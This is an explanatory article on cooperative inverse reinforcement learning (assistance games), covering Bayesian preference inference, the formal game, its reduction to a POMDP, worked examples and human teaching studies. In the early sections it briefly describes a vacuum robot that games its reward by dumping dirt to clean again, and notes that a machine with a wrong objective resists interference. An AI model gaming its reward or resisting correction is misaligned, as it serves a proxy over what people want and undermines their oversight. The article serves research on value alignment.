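# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the proposal to measure human state directly

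## Why a robot would have to learn what a person wants

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a robot working towards a shared goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In the model, both players receive the same payoff, set by a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for the person). The robot has to learn this function from what the person does. "Robot" here means any AI system, with or without a body. Later papers call the model an assistance game.

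CIRL is an attempt to solve the value alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Designers usually give a machine its objective by writing it down, and CIRL is based on the observation that people do this badly.

### Objectives that come out wrong

The worry is about as old as machines that learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, discussed checkers programs that could outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He expected such machines to find strategies that nobody had foreseen, faster than people could react. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, a mountain of unsaleable bottles has bankrupted the business.

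Wiener warned that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, people need to be certain beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not a "colorful imitation" of it. He wrote that trouble comes when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it. CIRL models almost exactly this situation as a game.

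Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a smaller case from the AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Suppose a vacuum robot earns a point for each piece of dirt it cleans up. It gets ten points for cleaning up ten pieces. If it then dumps the dirt back on the carpet and cleans it up again, it gets ten more, so the best policy under this rule is to keep doing this forever. The robot is following its rule correctly, but the designer wanted a clean floor and rewarded the activity that normally produces one. Rewarding the clean floor itself would close the loophole, but that rule would still leave out the sleeping baby, the loose cable behind the sofa and anything else the owner cares about but never thought to list.

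Even a complete list of what a person wants would not be enough for a robot to act on, because the items compete. A driver wants to arrive soon, keep a safe distance and avoid hard braking, but can't fully achieve all three. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as their example because it is hard to write down exactly how to trade off these aims, even though plenty of people can drive.

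Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the fault is common to the whole field of AI. In what he calls the standard model, people supply an objective and the machine optimises it. His everyday example is social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks can do so by showing people what they like, but also by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. A wrong objective is more dangerous in a more capable machine, because the machine will be better at achieving it and at resisting interference.

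### Rewards, policies and hidden states

Decisions over time are usually described formally as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.) A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, often with later rewards discounted, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error, as the machine acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy.

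In an MDP, the decision-maker can see the whole state, but in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden. A robot that serves drinks can see the cups and the kettle, but it can't see which drink its owner prefers. It instead holds a belief, which in this field means a probability distribution over the possibilities. CIRL represents everything the robot does not know about the reward function as a set of unknown numbers, theta (θ), so the robot's belief is a distribution over values of theta.

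The robot updates its beliefs about theta using Bayes' rule. For each possible theta, it multiplies the probability it assigned before (the prior) by the probability that a person with that theta would have done what this person just did. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2021), who surveyed the field, describe using recorded car trajectories at freeway entry ramps to learn how a typical driver weighs safety against speed at a difficult merge. The preference for safety over speed still applies when the road changes, whereas a policy copied from the drivers breaks easily.

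### Reading a preference from a choice

To infer a preference from an action, the robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward function acts. The simplest assumption is that people always take the best action, but then a single mistake can permanently mislead the robot. If someone who prefers coffee absent-mindedly chooses tea once, the robot would conclude that they do not prefer coffee, and no number of later coffees could change that conclusion.

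Most work uses a softer assumption, Boltzmann rationality, named after a formula in statistical physics. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and worse ones still happen. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(beta times its value), or in full:

P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′, θ))

Here Q(a, θ) is the value of action a to a person whose reward function has parameters θ, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always picking the best action.

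Take a person who picks coffee over tea while a robot watches. The robot considers two possibilities: the person prefers coffee, and values it 1 unit above tea, or the person prefers tea by the same margin. It starts with a belief of 0.5 in each and assumes that beta is 2. If the person prefers coffee, the coffee option has weight exp(2 × 1), about 7.39, against exp(0) = 1 for tea, so the person picks coffee with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.881. Someone who prefers tea picks coffee with probability 1 / 8.39, or 0.119. Bayes' rule then gives

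(0.5 × 0.881) / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881

and the robot's belief that the person prefers coffee has risen from 0.5 to 0.881. A second coffee would take it to 0.982. If the second drink were tea instead, the two observations would cancel and the belief would go back to 0.5.

The robot's belief depends heavily on the value it assumed for beta. With beta at 5, the same single choice of cup gives a belief of 0.993, and with beta at 0 the robot learns nothing. Beta and the size of the preference also enter the formula only as a product, so the robot can't tell from this choice alone whether the person is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one.

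*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) still describes IRL methods as assuming that people choose the best action, with some noise, and notes a large psychological literature on how people depart from this assumption. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) listed understanding the "sub rationality" of real humans among the remaining work.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to CIRL

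Russell posed the IRL problem in a short 1998 conference paper. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. They had to choose because far too many reward functions qualify. Even one that gives zero to everything makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observation without explaining it. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it with rules of thumb, such as preferring the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They could also add a penalty that favours simple reward functions, with rewards in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

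Abbeel and Ng's 2004 driving paper assumed an expert demonstrator and a reward function that sums known features of the situation with unknown weights. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir made IRL explicitly Bayesian by putting a prior over rewards, and in 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues published a related method that handles noisy behaviour. Both treat the demonstrator as a noisy expert in the Boltzmann sense. With a prior and a noise model, having many possible reward functions is less of a problem, because the robot can assign probabilities to them and wait for more evidence.

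*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan for solving alignment with IRL. The plan was to take a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, run IRL on it to recover a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximise that function. People saw many problems with this at the time, and the retrospective presents CIRL as a response to some of them.

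Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name two flaws in plain IRL. One is that a robot that adopts the reward function it has inferred takes on the person's desires. If it observed someone's morning routine, it could infer a desire for coffee and then seek coffee for itself. They consider this easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, so that it uses what it learns about coffee only to serve the person better.

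The other flaw, which is harder to repair, is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as if no one were learning from them. Efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone making a quick cup of coffee doesn't open the cupboard with the backup supplies or show what to do when the pot has sat too long on the hot plate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would slow down and explain, and the robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol or make a bad first cup under supervision. Plain IRL allows none of this, because the robot only watches the person do the task.

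A separate line of work had already dealt with the robot that wants coffee. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an assistant that treats the user's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) named the general class hidden-goal MDPs, and the journal version of the 2007 paper (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gave the full account. The user picks one goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and every action the user takes, but never the goal, and it tries to maximise the user's reward.

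After each action, the assistant multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have taken that action, and rescales. This is the same calculation as in the coffee-and-tea example, with goals in place of drinks. The human model also starts as the same Boltzmann formula, which the assistant then adjusts to the particular user's habits. In one test, users crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, opening a door at every step, while the assistant tried to guess where they were going and open the right door first. Twelve graduate students did this task and a kitchen task, and the assistants substantially reduced their work in both. Fern and colleagues say that the method depends on how closely the assumed policy matches the user's real one.

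In the hidden-goal model, the user is part of the environment. The user's policy depends on the current state and the goal but not on what the assistant believes, so the user has no reason to teach it. CIRL makes the person a second decision-maker in the same problem, who may give up a little reward now so that the robot understands more later.

### Russell's three principles

Russell put the general idea into three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as guidance for developers (they are not rules to code into a machine):

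1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what people prefer.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

The second principle departs from most earlier AI research by making the machine uncertain about its objective. Russell points out that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot be sure of the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but mostly went on treating the objective as certain. This is justified if the machine can never learn more about the objective, because it can then average over the possibilities and treat the average as a definite goal without losing anything. Once the machine can get evidence about the objective, though, averaging alone can do worse than learning first. Suppose the drinks robot must serve one cup,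 worth 1 if it is the preferred drink and 0 otherwise. With no evidence, it can expect only 0.5 whichever drink it pours. If it first watches the person choose once, with beta at 2 as before, and then serves the same drink, it can expect 0.881. A robot that knows it is uncertain about the objective therefore has a reason to pay attention to people that a robot with a fixed objective lacks.

The wording of the third principle has changed over the years. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published, Russell called behaviour the "best source" of information about human values. In a later set (Future of Life Institute, 2019) he called it "the source", and in the book he called it the "ultimate" source. The later wordings make everything depend on behaviour, while "best" had left room for other, worse sources. Russell does define behaviour broadly, though, as any choice between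 options. He still held this view in September 2026, when, according to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Stuart Russell*, he said on a podcast that people give evidence about the future they want whenever they choose.

A rival proposal is to measure the person's state directly, using signals from the brain or body, in the hope that this will be more accurate than inferring what they feel or value from their behavior. The robot would then depend on a decoder, a model trained to estimate that state from the signals, instead of a model of how people choose.

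## The game in which human and robot share one reward function

A CIRL game has two players, the human H and the robot R. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it by seven parts:

- S, the set of states that the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and the actions open to the robot.
- T, the transition probabilities. T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s.
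- Θ, the set of possible values of theta. The human sees the true value and the robot does not.
- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward function. Both players receive this same reward.
- P₀, the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and theta. Both players know it.
- γ (gamma), a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full value.

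Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a small kitchen as an example. The human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but can't tell the robot which. The state is the amount of each ingredient on the counter. At every step, each player prepares one portion of one ingredient or does nothing. Theta is the recipe, and the reward is 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise. Theta can also be much richer. In a coding task, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), it could be a set of test cases the finished program should pass.

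Before play starts, chance draws a starting state and a theta from the prior, and the human sees both. Suppose theta is soup. In the first step, the players see an empty counter and act at the same time. The human prepares tomatoes, and the robot prepares bread, since both recipes need it. Each then sees what the other did. Someone who wanted a sandwich would have had little reason to prepare tomatoes, so the robot now believes soup is far more likely. In the second step, the human prepares more tomatoes, the robot prepares the meat, and the soup is complete. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives after two steps is worth 0.95² = 0.9025 at the start. In some later versions, the players take turns instead. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own.

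The robot "receives" the reward only in the sense that it counts towards the robot's score. The robot's policy takes only past states and actions as inputs, so the robot never sees the reward. If it could, it might often work out theta from the rewards alone, without paying attention to the human.

Because the human and the robot share the same reward, nobody has to program the human to teach or the robot to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem from economics, in which an employer looks for incentives that will make an employee maximise the employer's profit. Those incentives have to account for the employee's own desires. The robot in CIRL has no desires of its own, so the whole difficulty is that the human knows the reward function and the robot doesn't.

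### Reducing two players to one

A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the optimal pair earns the highest expected discounted reward. Finding this pair seems very hard because the human's best action depends on what the robot will infer from it, and the robot's correct inference depends on how the human chooses actions.

A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a problem in which several players with different information pursue one goal. In general, each player keeps seeing things that the others do not, so to plan well it needs beliefs about what the others have seen and what they believe in turn. Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

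CIRL games avoid most of this because the players' information differs only in theta, which the human learns at the start. Both players see everything that happens afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013. It introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees the states and actions but does not know theta. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, which is a table with one action for every possible theta. In the kitchen, the coordinator might say, "Human, prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup. Robot, prepare bread." The human then takes the action listed for the true theta.

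The coordinator is a single decision-maker who can't see part of the state, so its problem is a POMDP. By Theorem 1, every CIRL game has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and for every pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same reward. If the kitchen counter can hold zero, one or two portions of each of three ingredients, there are 27 world states, and with two possible recipes the POMDP has only 54 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private history of observations, which gets longer with every step.

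The proof has to show that the coordinator and the two players can imitate each other. The coordinator can imitate any pair of policies by filling in the table with what the human would do under each theta. The players can imitate the coordinator by each running a private copy of it, since it uses only what both players can see. The robot works out the full output, does its own part and ignores the table, which holds the human's instructions. One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the proof wrong or unclear at this point because the robot can't carry out those instructions, but it doesn't need to. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), spells out the argument for both players.

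In any POMDP, the decision-maker can act optimally using only its current belief, without remembering the history that led to it. The coordinator is uncertain only about theta, and the robot has seen everything the coordinator has, so they have the same belief. Hence there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about theta, and the human uses the state, the true theta and the robot's belief. The human can calculate that belief because both players start from the same prior and see the same events.

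In the tea-and-coffee example, the robot had a fixed formula for how likely each action was. In this game, unlike in an ordinary POMDP, the likelihoods come from the human's policy, which is part of what the planner chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* stresses that the robot's new belief therefore depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action the robot saw. Tomatoes are evidence that the human wants soup only if people who want sandwiches would have done something else.

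The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator has many tables to choose from. With four possible actions (three ingredients or nothing) and two recipes, there are 4² = 16 tables for the human. Combined with the robot's four actions, these give the coordinator 64 choices at every step. With six recipes there would be 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384. In general the number is |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴿ|, so it grows exponentially with the number of possible thetas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem, though much easier than a general Dec-POMDP, "may still be very challenging". Malik and colleagues later found a way to avoid listing the tables.

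### Paperclips and staples

The remaining two theorems concern apprenticeship, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model as a CIRL game with two phases. The human and the robot take turns acting in the learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in the deployment phase.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the game with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends. Making both products yields 100 items instead of 90, so it is the better choice when the human values the two about equally.

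By the time the robot moves, it has nothing more to learn, so it can act on the average theta under its belief without losing anything, as Russell pointed out. Every action's value is linear in theta, so its average over the belief equals its value at the average theta. If m is that average, then 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot should make 50 of each when m is between 4/9 and 5/9, only staples when m is lower, and only paperclips when m is higher. More generally, the robot's optimal policy in the deployment phase is the one that would be best if theta were known to equal its mean (Theorem 2).

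Suppose the human makes two staples when theta is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. If the robot knows this rule and sees the human make two staples, its belief about theta is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for the mixture and 15 for paperclips.

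Plain IRL assumes that the human takes whatever action earns the most right now, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert. An expert with theta below 0.5 makes two staples, and one with theta above 0.5 makes two paperclips. At exactly 0.5 all three options are worth the same, and the rule has the expert make one of each.

The robot's best response to an expert is to infer theta by IRL and then act on the mean. If the human makes two staples, the robot's belief about theta is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which are worth 67.5, rather than 50 of each item, which are worth 50. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if the human makes two paperclips. If the human makes one of each, the robot is certain that theta is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. IRL is thus the robot's part of one particular pair of policies within CIRL,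 in which the human acts as if there were no robot.

Now hold the robot's policy fixed and let the human take it into account. The human's two items bring the robot's 50, 90 or 100 along with them, so the real choice is between three totals:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total value | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
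| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At a theta of 0.49, an expert makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth only 1. The robot then makes 90 staples for a person who only slightly prefers them, and the total is 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, losing 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51. So the expert's action is not the human's best response, even though the robot is expecting an expert. This is Theorem 3, which in symbols is that there are apprenticeship games in which br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where br(π) is the best response to the policy π and πᴱ is the expert's policy.

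The table also shows where the human should switch. Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). The human's best response is to make one of each when θ is between these two values, whereas the expert does so only at a single value of θ.

A robot that knows about the new rule has to interpret each action differently. After the human makes one of each, the robot's belief now covers the interval from 41/92 to 51/92, but the mean is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. After the human makes two staples, its belief runs from 0 to 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and it still makes 90 staples. The robot has no reason to change what it does, so the human has no reason to change either. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair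 is an equilibrium.

In this game, the equilibrium pair earns little more than an expert paired with a robot that runs IRL. If the robot learned nothing and always made 50 of each, it and an expert would together earn 51.5 on average over all values of theta. With an expert demonstration and a robot that runs IRL, the average is 69, and with the equilibrium pair it is about 69.27. Nearly all of the improvement comes from having the robot learn from the human at all. At equilibrium, the human acts differently from an expert for only about 11 per cent of thetas. Theorem 3 proves that expert demonstrations can fall short, and the example was built to be solved by hand. In a simulated navigation task in the same paper, demonstrations designed to teach had a much larger advantage over expert ones.

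One of the reviewers asked whether the result depends on giving the two players different actions. In the office example it does. If the robot could also make only two items, splitting its effort would never beat specialising, and an expert at 0.49 would have nothing to gain by making one of each. If instead the human had the robot's larger set of options, an expert at 0.49 would choose 50 of each, and the robot would rightly copy that. The problem arises because the best action for the human's small task is a poor guide to what the robot should do in its larger one. Different abilities can cause this, but it can also happen without them, as in the navigation task, where both players moved in the same four directions but the robot had to start its own run from a random place.

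Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that people who have used an apprenticeship system for a while can be expected to give demonstrations that help it learn, even if they do the task less well as a result. This breaks the designers' assumption that users will demonstrate expert behaviour. In the office supplies example, the broken assumption does no harm. A robot that still expects an expert will conclude from one of each that theta is exactly 0.5, which may be false, but 50 of each is still the right response. The same mistake could do harm in other tasks, and the paper points out that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software.

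### What the game assumes

The theorems depend on six assumptions, some of them in the definition of the game and some in the idea of an optimal pair of policies:

- The human knows theta. Real people often find out what they like by trying things. A later chapter of Hadfield-Menell's dissertation drops this assumption and considers a human who has to learn from experience which of several options pays best.
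- Theta never changes. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let it differ from one round to the next, on condition that the whole sequence is fixed before play begins.
- Both players know the prior. A reviewer of the 2016 paper found this strange and suggested treating P₀ as simply the robot's initial belief. That makes sense from the robot's side, but the human still has to know what the belief is in order to predict how the robot will interpret an action.
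- Each player sees the state and the other's actions. If the robot had a camera whose pictures the human never saw, the human could no longer work out the robot's belief, and the neat reduction to |S| · |Θ| hidden states would fail.
- There is one human.
- The two players can agree on their policies before the human sees theta, and the human then follows the plan without mistakes. Malik and colleagues call perfect rationality an unrealistic assumption and replace it with a noisier human model, such as Boltzmann rationality.

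With several humans, the game stops being fully cooperative. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the robot tries to maximise a combined measure of everyone's reward, such as the sum, but each person cares only about their own, so people can gain by misleading the robot. Suppose two people show a heating system what temperature they like, and it settles on the average. If one likes 20 degrees and the other 24, honest demonstrations lead to 22. But the second person can behave like someone who wants 28 and get exactly 24. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a person can quickly compute such a misleading demonstration against a standard IRL method. They also apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies, roughly, that any procedure for combining people's demonstrations can be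 manipulated this way unless it lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. They propose learning from actions that affect the reward of the people who take them, so that people lose reward by giving false demonstrations. For example, when three people vote on three options, a voter can gain by voting dishonestly for one third of all possible preferences. If each voter also receives the reward of the option they vote for, this falls to one ninth. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same problem among the labelers whose judgments developers use to train language models, and defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeler can expect to gain by reporting false preferences.

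### Agreeing on a plan

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede more about advance agreement than about any of the other five assumptions. They write that computing an optimal pair of policies is not the same as solving the game, because that pair is only the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand. The reduction to a POMDP treats both players as if someone could program them to follow one plan. They call this "clearly infeasible in reality", although such a plan might still help to train people as better teachers. They leave to future work the question of how two independent players settle on policies that fit each other.

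In the office supplies example, the two players could adopt the reverse of the ordinary convention, so that two staples mean the human wants paperclips and two paperclips mean the human wants staples. A human who cares only about paperclips then makes two worthless staples, and the robot responds with 90 paperclips, for a total of 90. The ordinary convention would have given 92. Neither player can do better by switching alone, because a human who made two paperclips would get 90 staples in return. The reversed convention is therefore also an equilibrium, though a worse one. The result is much worse if the players follow different conventions. If the human uses the ordinary one and the robot the reversed one, the human ends up with two useful paperclips and 90 worthless staples, for a total of 2.

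In this case most people would probably choose the better convention, since it is also how an expert would act. Hadfield-Menell constructs a game with no such hint. The human gives a demonstration on terrain without lava, where several routes are equally good. Theta determines whether lava is good or bad, with equal probability, and the robot must later choose between an area with lava and one without. If the human picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess, and neither player can improve on this alone. They could do better by using the routes as a code, with one route for "lava is good" and another for "lava is bad". But the opposite code would work just as well, and nothing in the game favours either. If the players adopt different codes, the robot chooses wrongly every time, which is worse than guessing.

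A decade after the original paper, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, took up the coordination problem. The players repeat a short game over many rounds. In each round, the human sees the current theta and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. Each player follows its own learning algorithm, and no one plans for the pair. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight.

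The human and the assistant can provably reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the benchmark's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T to the power 3/4 over T rounds. If they share in advance a codebook that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T. Ignoring constants, the codebook reduces the shortfall over 10,000 rounds from 1,000 to 100, or from 0.1 to 0.01 per round.

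The guaranteed share is limited to 63 per cent because there are too many possible policy pairs to search efficiently. Even a central planner who chose both policies could not guarantee a larger share with any efficient algorithm, unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different, turn out to be the same. A lack of coordination slows the players down, but in the long run it does not lower the share that an efficient method can guarantee.

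This is real progress on what the 2016 paper left open, but the assistant has an easier task because it sees the reward after every round, which the robot in a CIRL game never does. The result also demands more of the human, who must follow a prescribed algorithm that changes strategy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant can use any learning method that adapts quickly enough. The guarantee does not cover a person who teaches in their own way and changes habits at will.

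## How people teach and how the robot interprets it

What a robot should conclude from an action depends on why the person took it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example. A robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and has to find out whether walking on the grass is fine too. It watches someone who knows the answer walk to a goal. The routes over the pavement and the grass are equally short, and the person takes the pavement.

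If the person was only trying to reach the goal, taking the pavement is weak evidence that the grass is off limits. Someone allowed on the grass would still take the pavement half the time, while someone not allowed on it always would. From a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, that the grass is off limits. But if the person was trying to inform the robot, the belief should be 1, because a person allowed on the grass would have walked on it to show that. Both cases use the same calculation with a different model of the human.

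### Demonstrations chosen to teach

To find good demonstrations in tasks larger than the office supplies game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed a rule. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, with theta as the weights. Any two policies that produce the same expected feature totals then earn the same reward, so a robot that thinks it is watching an expert does best by reproducing the totals it saw. A human who knows this can pick the path τ that maximises

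φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) is the feature totals along the path, so the first term is the path's reward. φ_θ is the totals that the robot would expect, on average, from a person with weights θ. The second term penalizes the path for differing from those expected totals, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to avoid the penalty. With η at zero, the rule produces an ordinary expert demonstration. Ideally the penalty would measure how much reward the robot later loses by misunderstanding, but that takes a lot of computation, so the rule uses the squared distance instead.

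Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated grid. The human starts in the middle of the map and steers for the first half of the game, and the robot then starts from a random place and acts alone. The features measure closeness to certain points on the map, and each weight is a random number between −1 and 1. The robot learned using maximum-entropy IRL, the 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues. They compared expert and instructive demonstrations on 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on the theta it inferred instead of the true one.

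Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret than expert demonstrations with both numbers of features, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The robot's inferred reward function was also closer to the true one on two measures. The paper illustrates why with a map that has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond its location. The instructive path visits both areas, which is useful because the robot may start its own run next to the second.

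A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, using a parameter that works like beta. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, as in the coffee-and-tea example. If the robot expects perfection, many reward functions have the same best path, and the human cannot show it which of them is the true one. If it expects some noise, these reward functions predict slightly different behaviour, so the human can choose a path that fits the true one better than the others.

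### Whether people do this

A program played the human in the 2016 experiments, so they show that teaching would help, but not that people actually teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. In their opening example, the sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random samples of even numbers, but a teacher would choose the second because a learner who saw the first might conclude that the lesson was about the number 2. In their model, the teacher favours demonstrations that would lead an observer to assign high probability to the right reward function.

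In their first experiment, 60 online participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while the others had to show an unseen partner where it was. Reaching a goal already reveals its location, but participants who were showing a partner still tended to approach it from the side that ruled out the other goals. They did so in 1.82 of every three rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal.

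In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or take away two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. People who were doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and went back and forth over the boundaries between safe colours. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. They did not lose any points overall by taking these routes. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes nobody is teaching it, also recovered the true rewards better from the paths of people who were showing the task.

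The evidence from people working with a robot is weaker. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They told participants that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not. The student robot did only marginally better across all tasks (p = 0.08), and the gain was clear only in the hardest task, which had five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student robot. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". These results are only suggestive because the pilot had so few participants, most of them with technical backgrounds.

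A larger recent study reverses the roles, so that the helper has the private knowledge. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys on trays so that a stranger could work out which door each key opened. People's choices correlated closely (0.954) with a model that weighs walking distance against how well the placement informs the stranger, but much less (0.316) with a model that only minimises distance. Another 50 people then interpreted the placements. The model that assumes an informative designer fitted their interpretations only a little better than the one that doesn't (0.949 against 0.906). These are averages over many participants, and a good fit to the average can hide a minority who do something else.

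### From a literal robot to a pragmatic one

If people choose actions to inform the robot, the robot can take this into account when it interprets those actions, and people can then choose their actions with that interpretation in mind. The example of the path across the grass or the pavement illustrates this reasoning one step at a time.

1. The first human ignores the robot. If the grass is allowed, this person takes either route with equal probability, and otherwise always takes the pavement.
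2. The literal robot assumes this human. If it sees someone on the grass, it is certain that the grass is allowed. If it sees someone on the pavement, its belief that the grass is allowed falls from 0.5 to 0.33.
3. The pedagogic human anticipates the literal robot. If the grass is allowed, walking on it produces a belief of 1 and taking the pavement a belief of 0.33, so this person walks on the grass.
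4. The pragmatic robot anticipates the pedagogic human. It now treats a walk on the pavement as proof that the grass is off limits.

"Pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where it describes a listener who asks why a speaker chose these words and not others. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, brought the idea into CIRL, borrowing from a 2014 model of human teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths. They changed only the teacher's goal, from having the learner know the truth to getting the soup made, so a person in a CIRL game teaches only as far as this helps make the soup.

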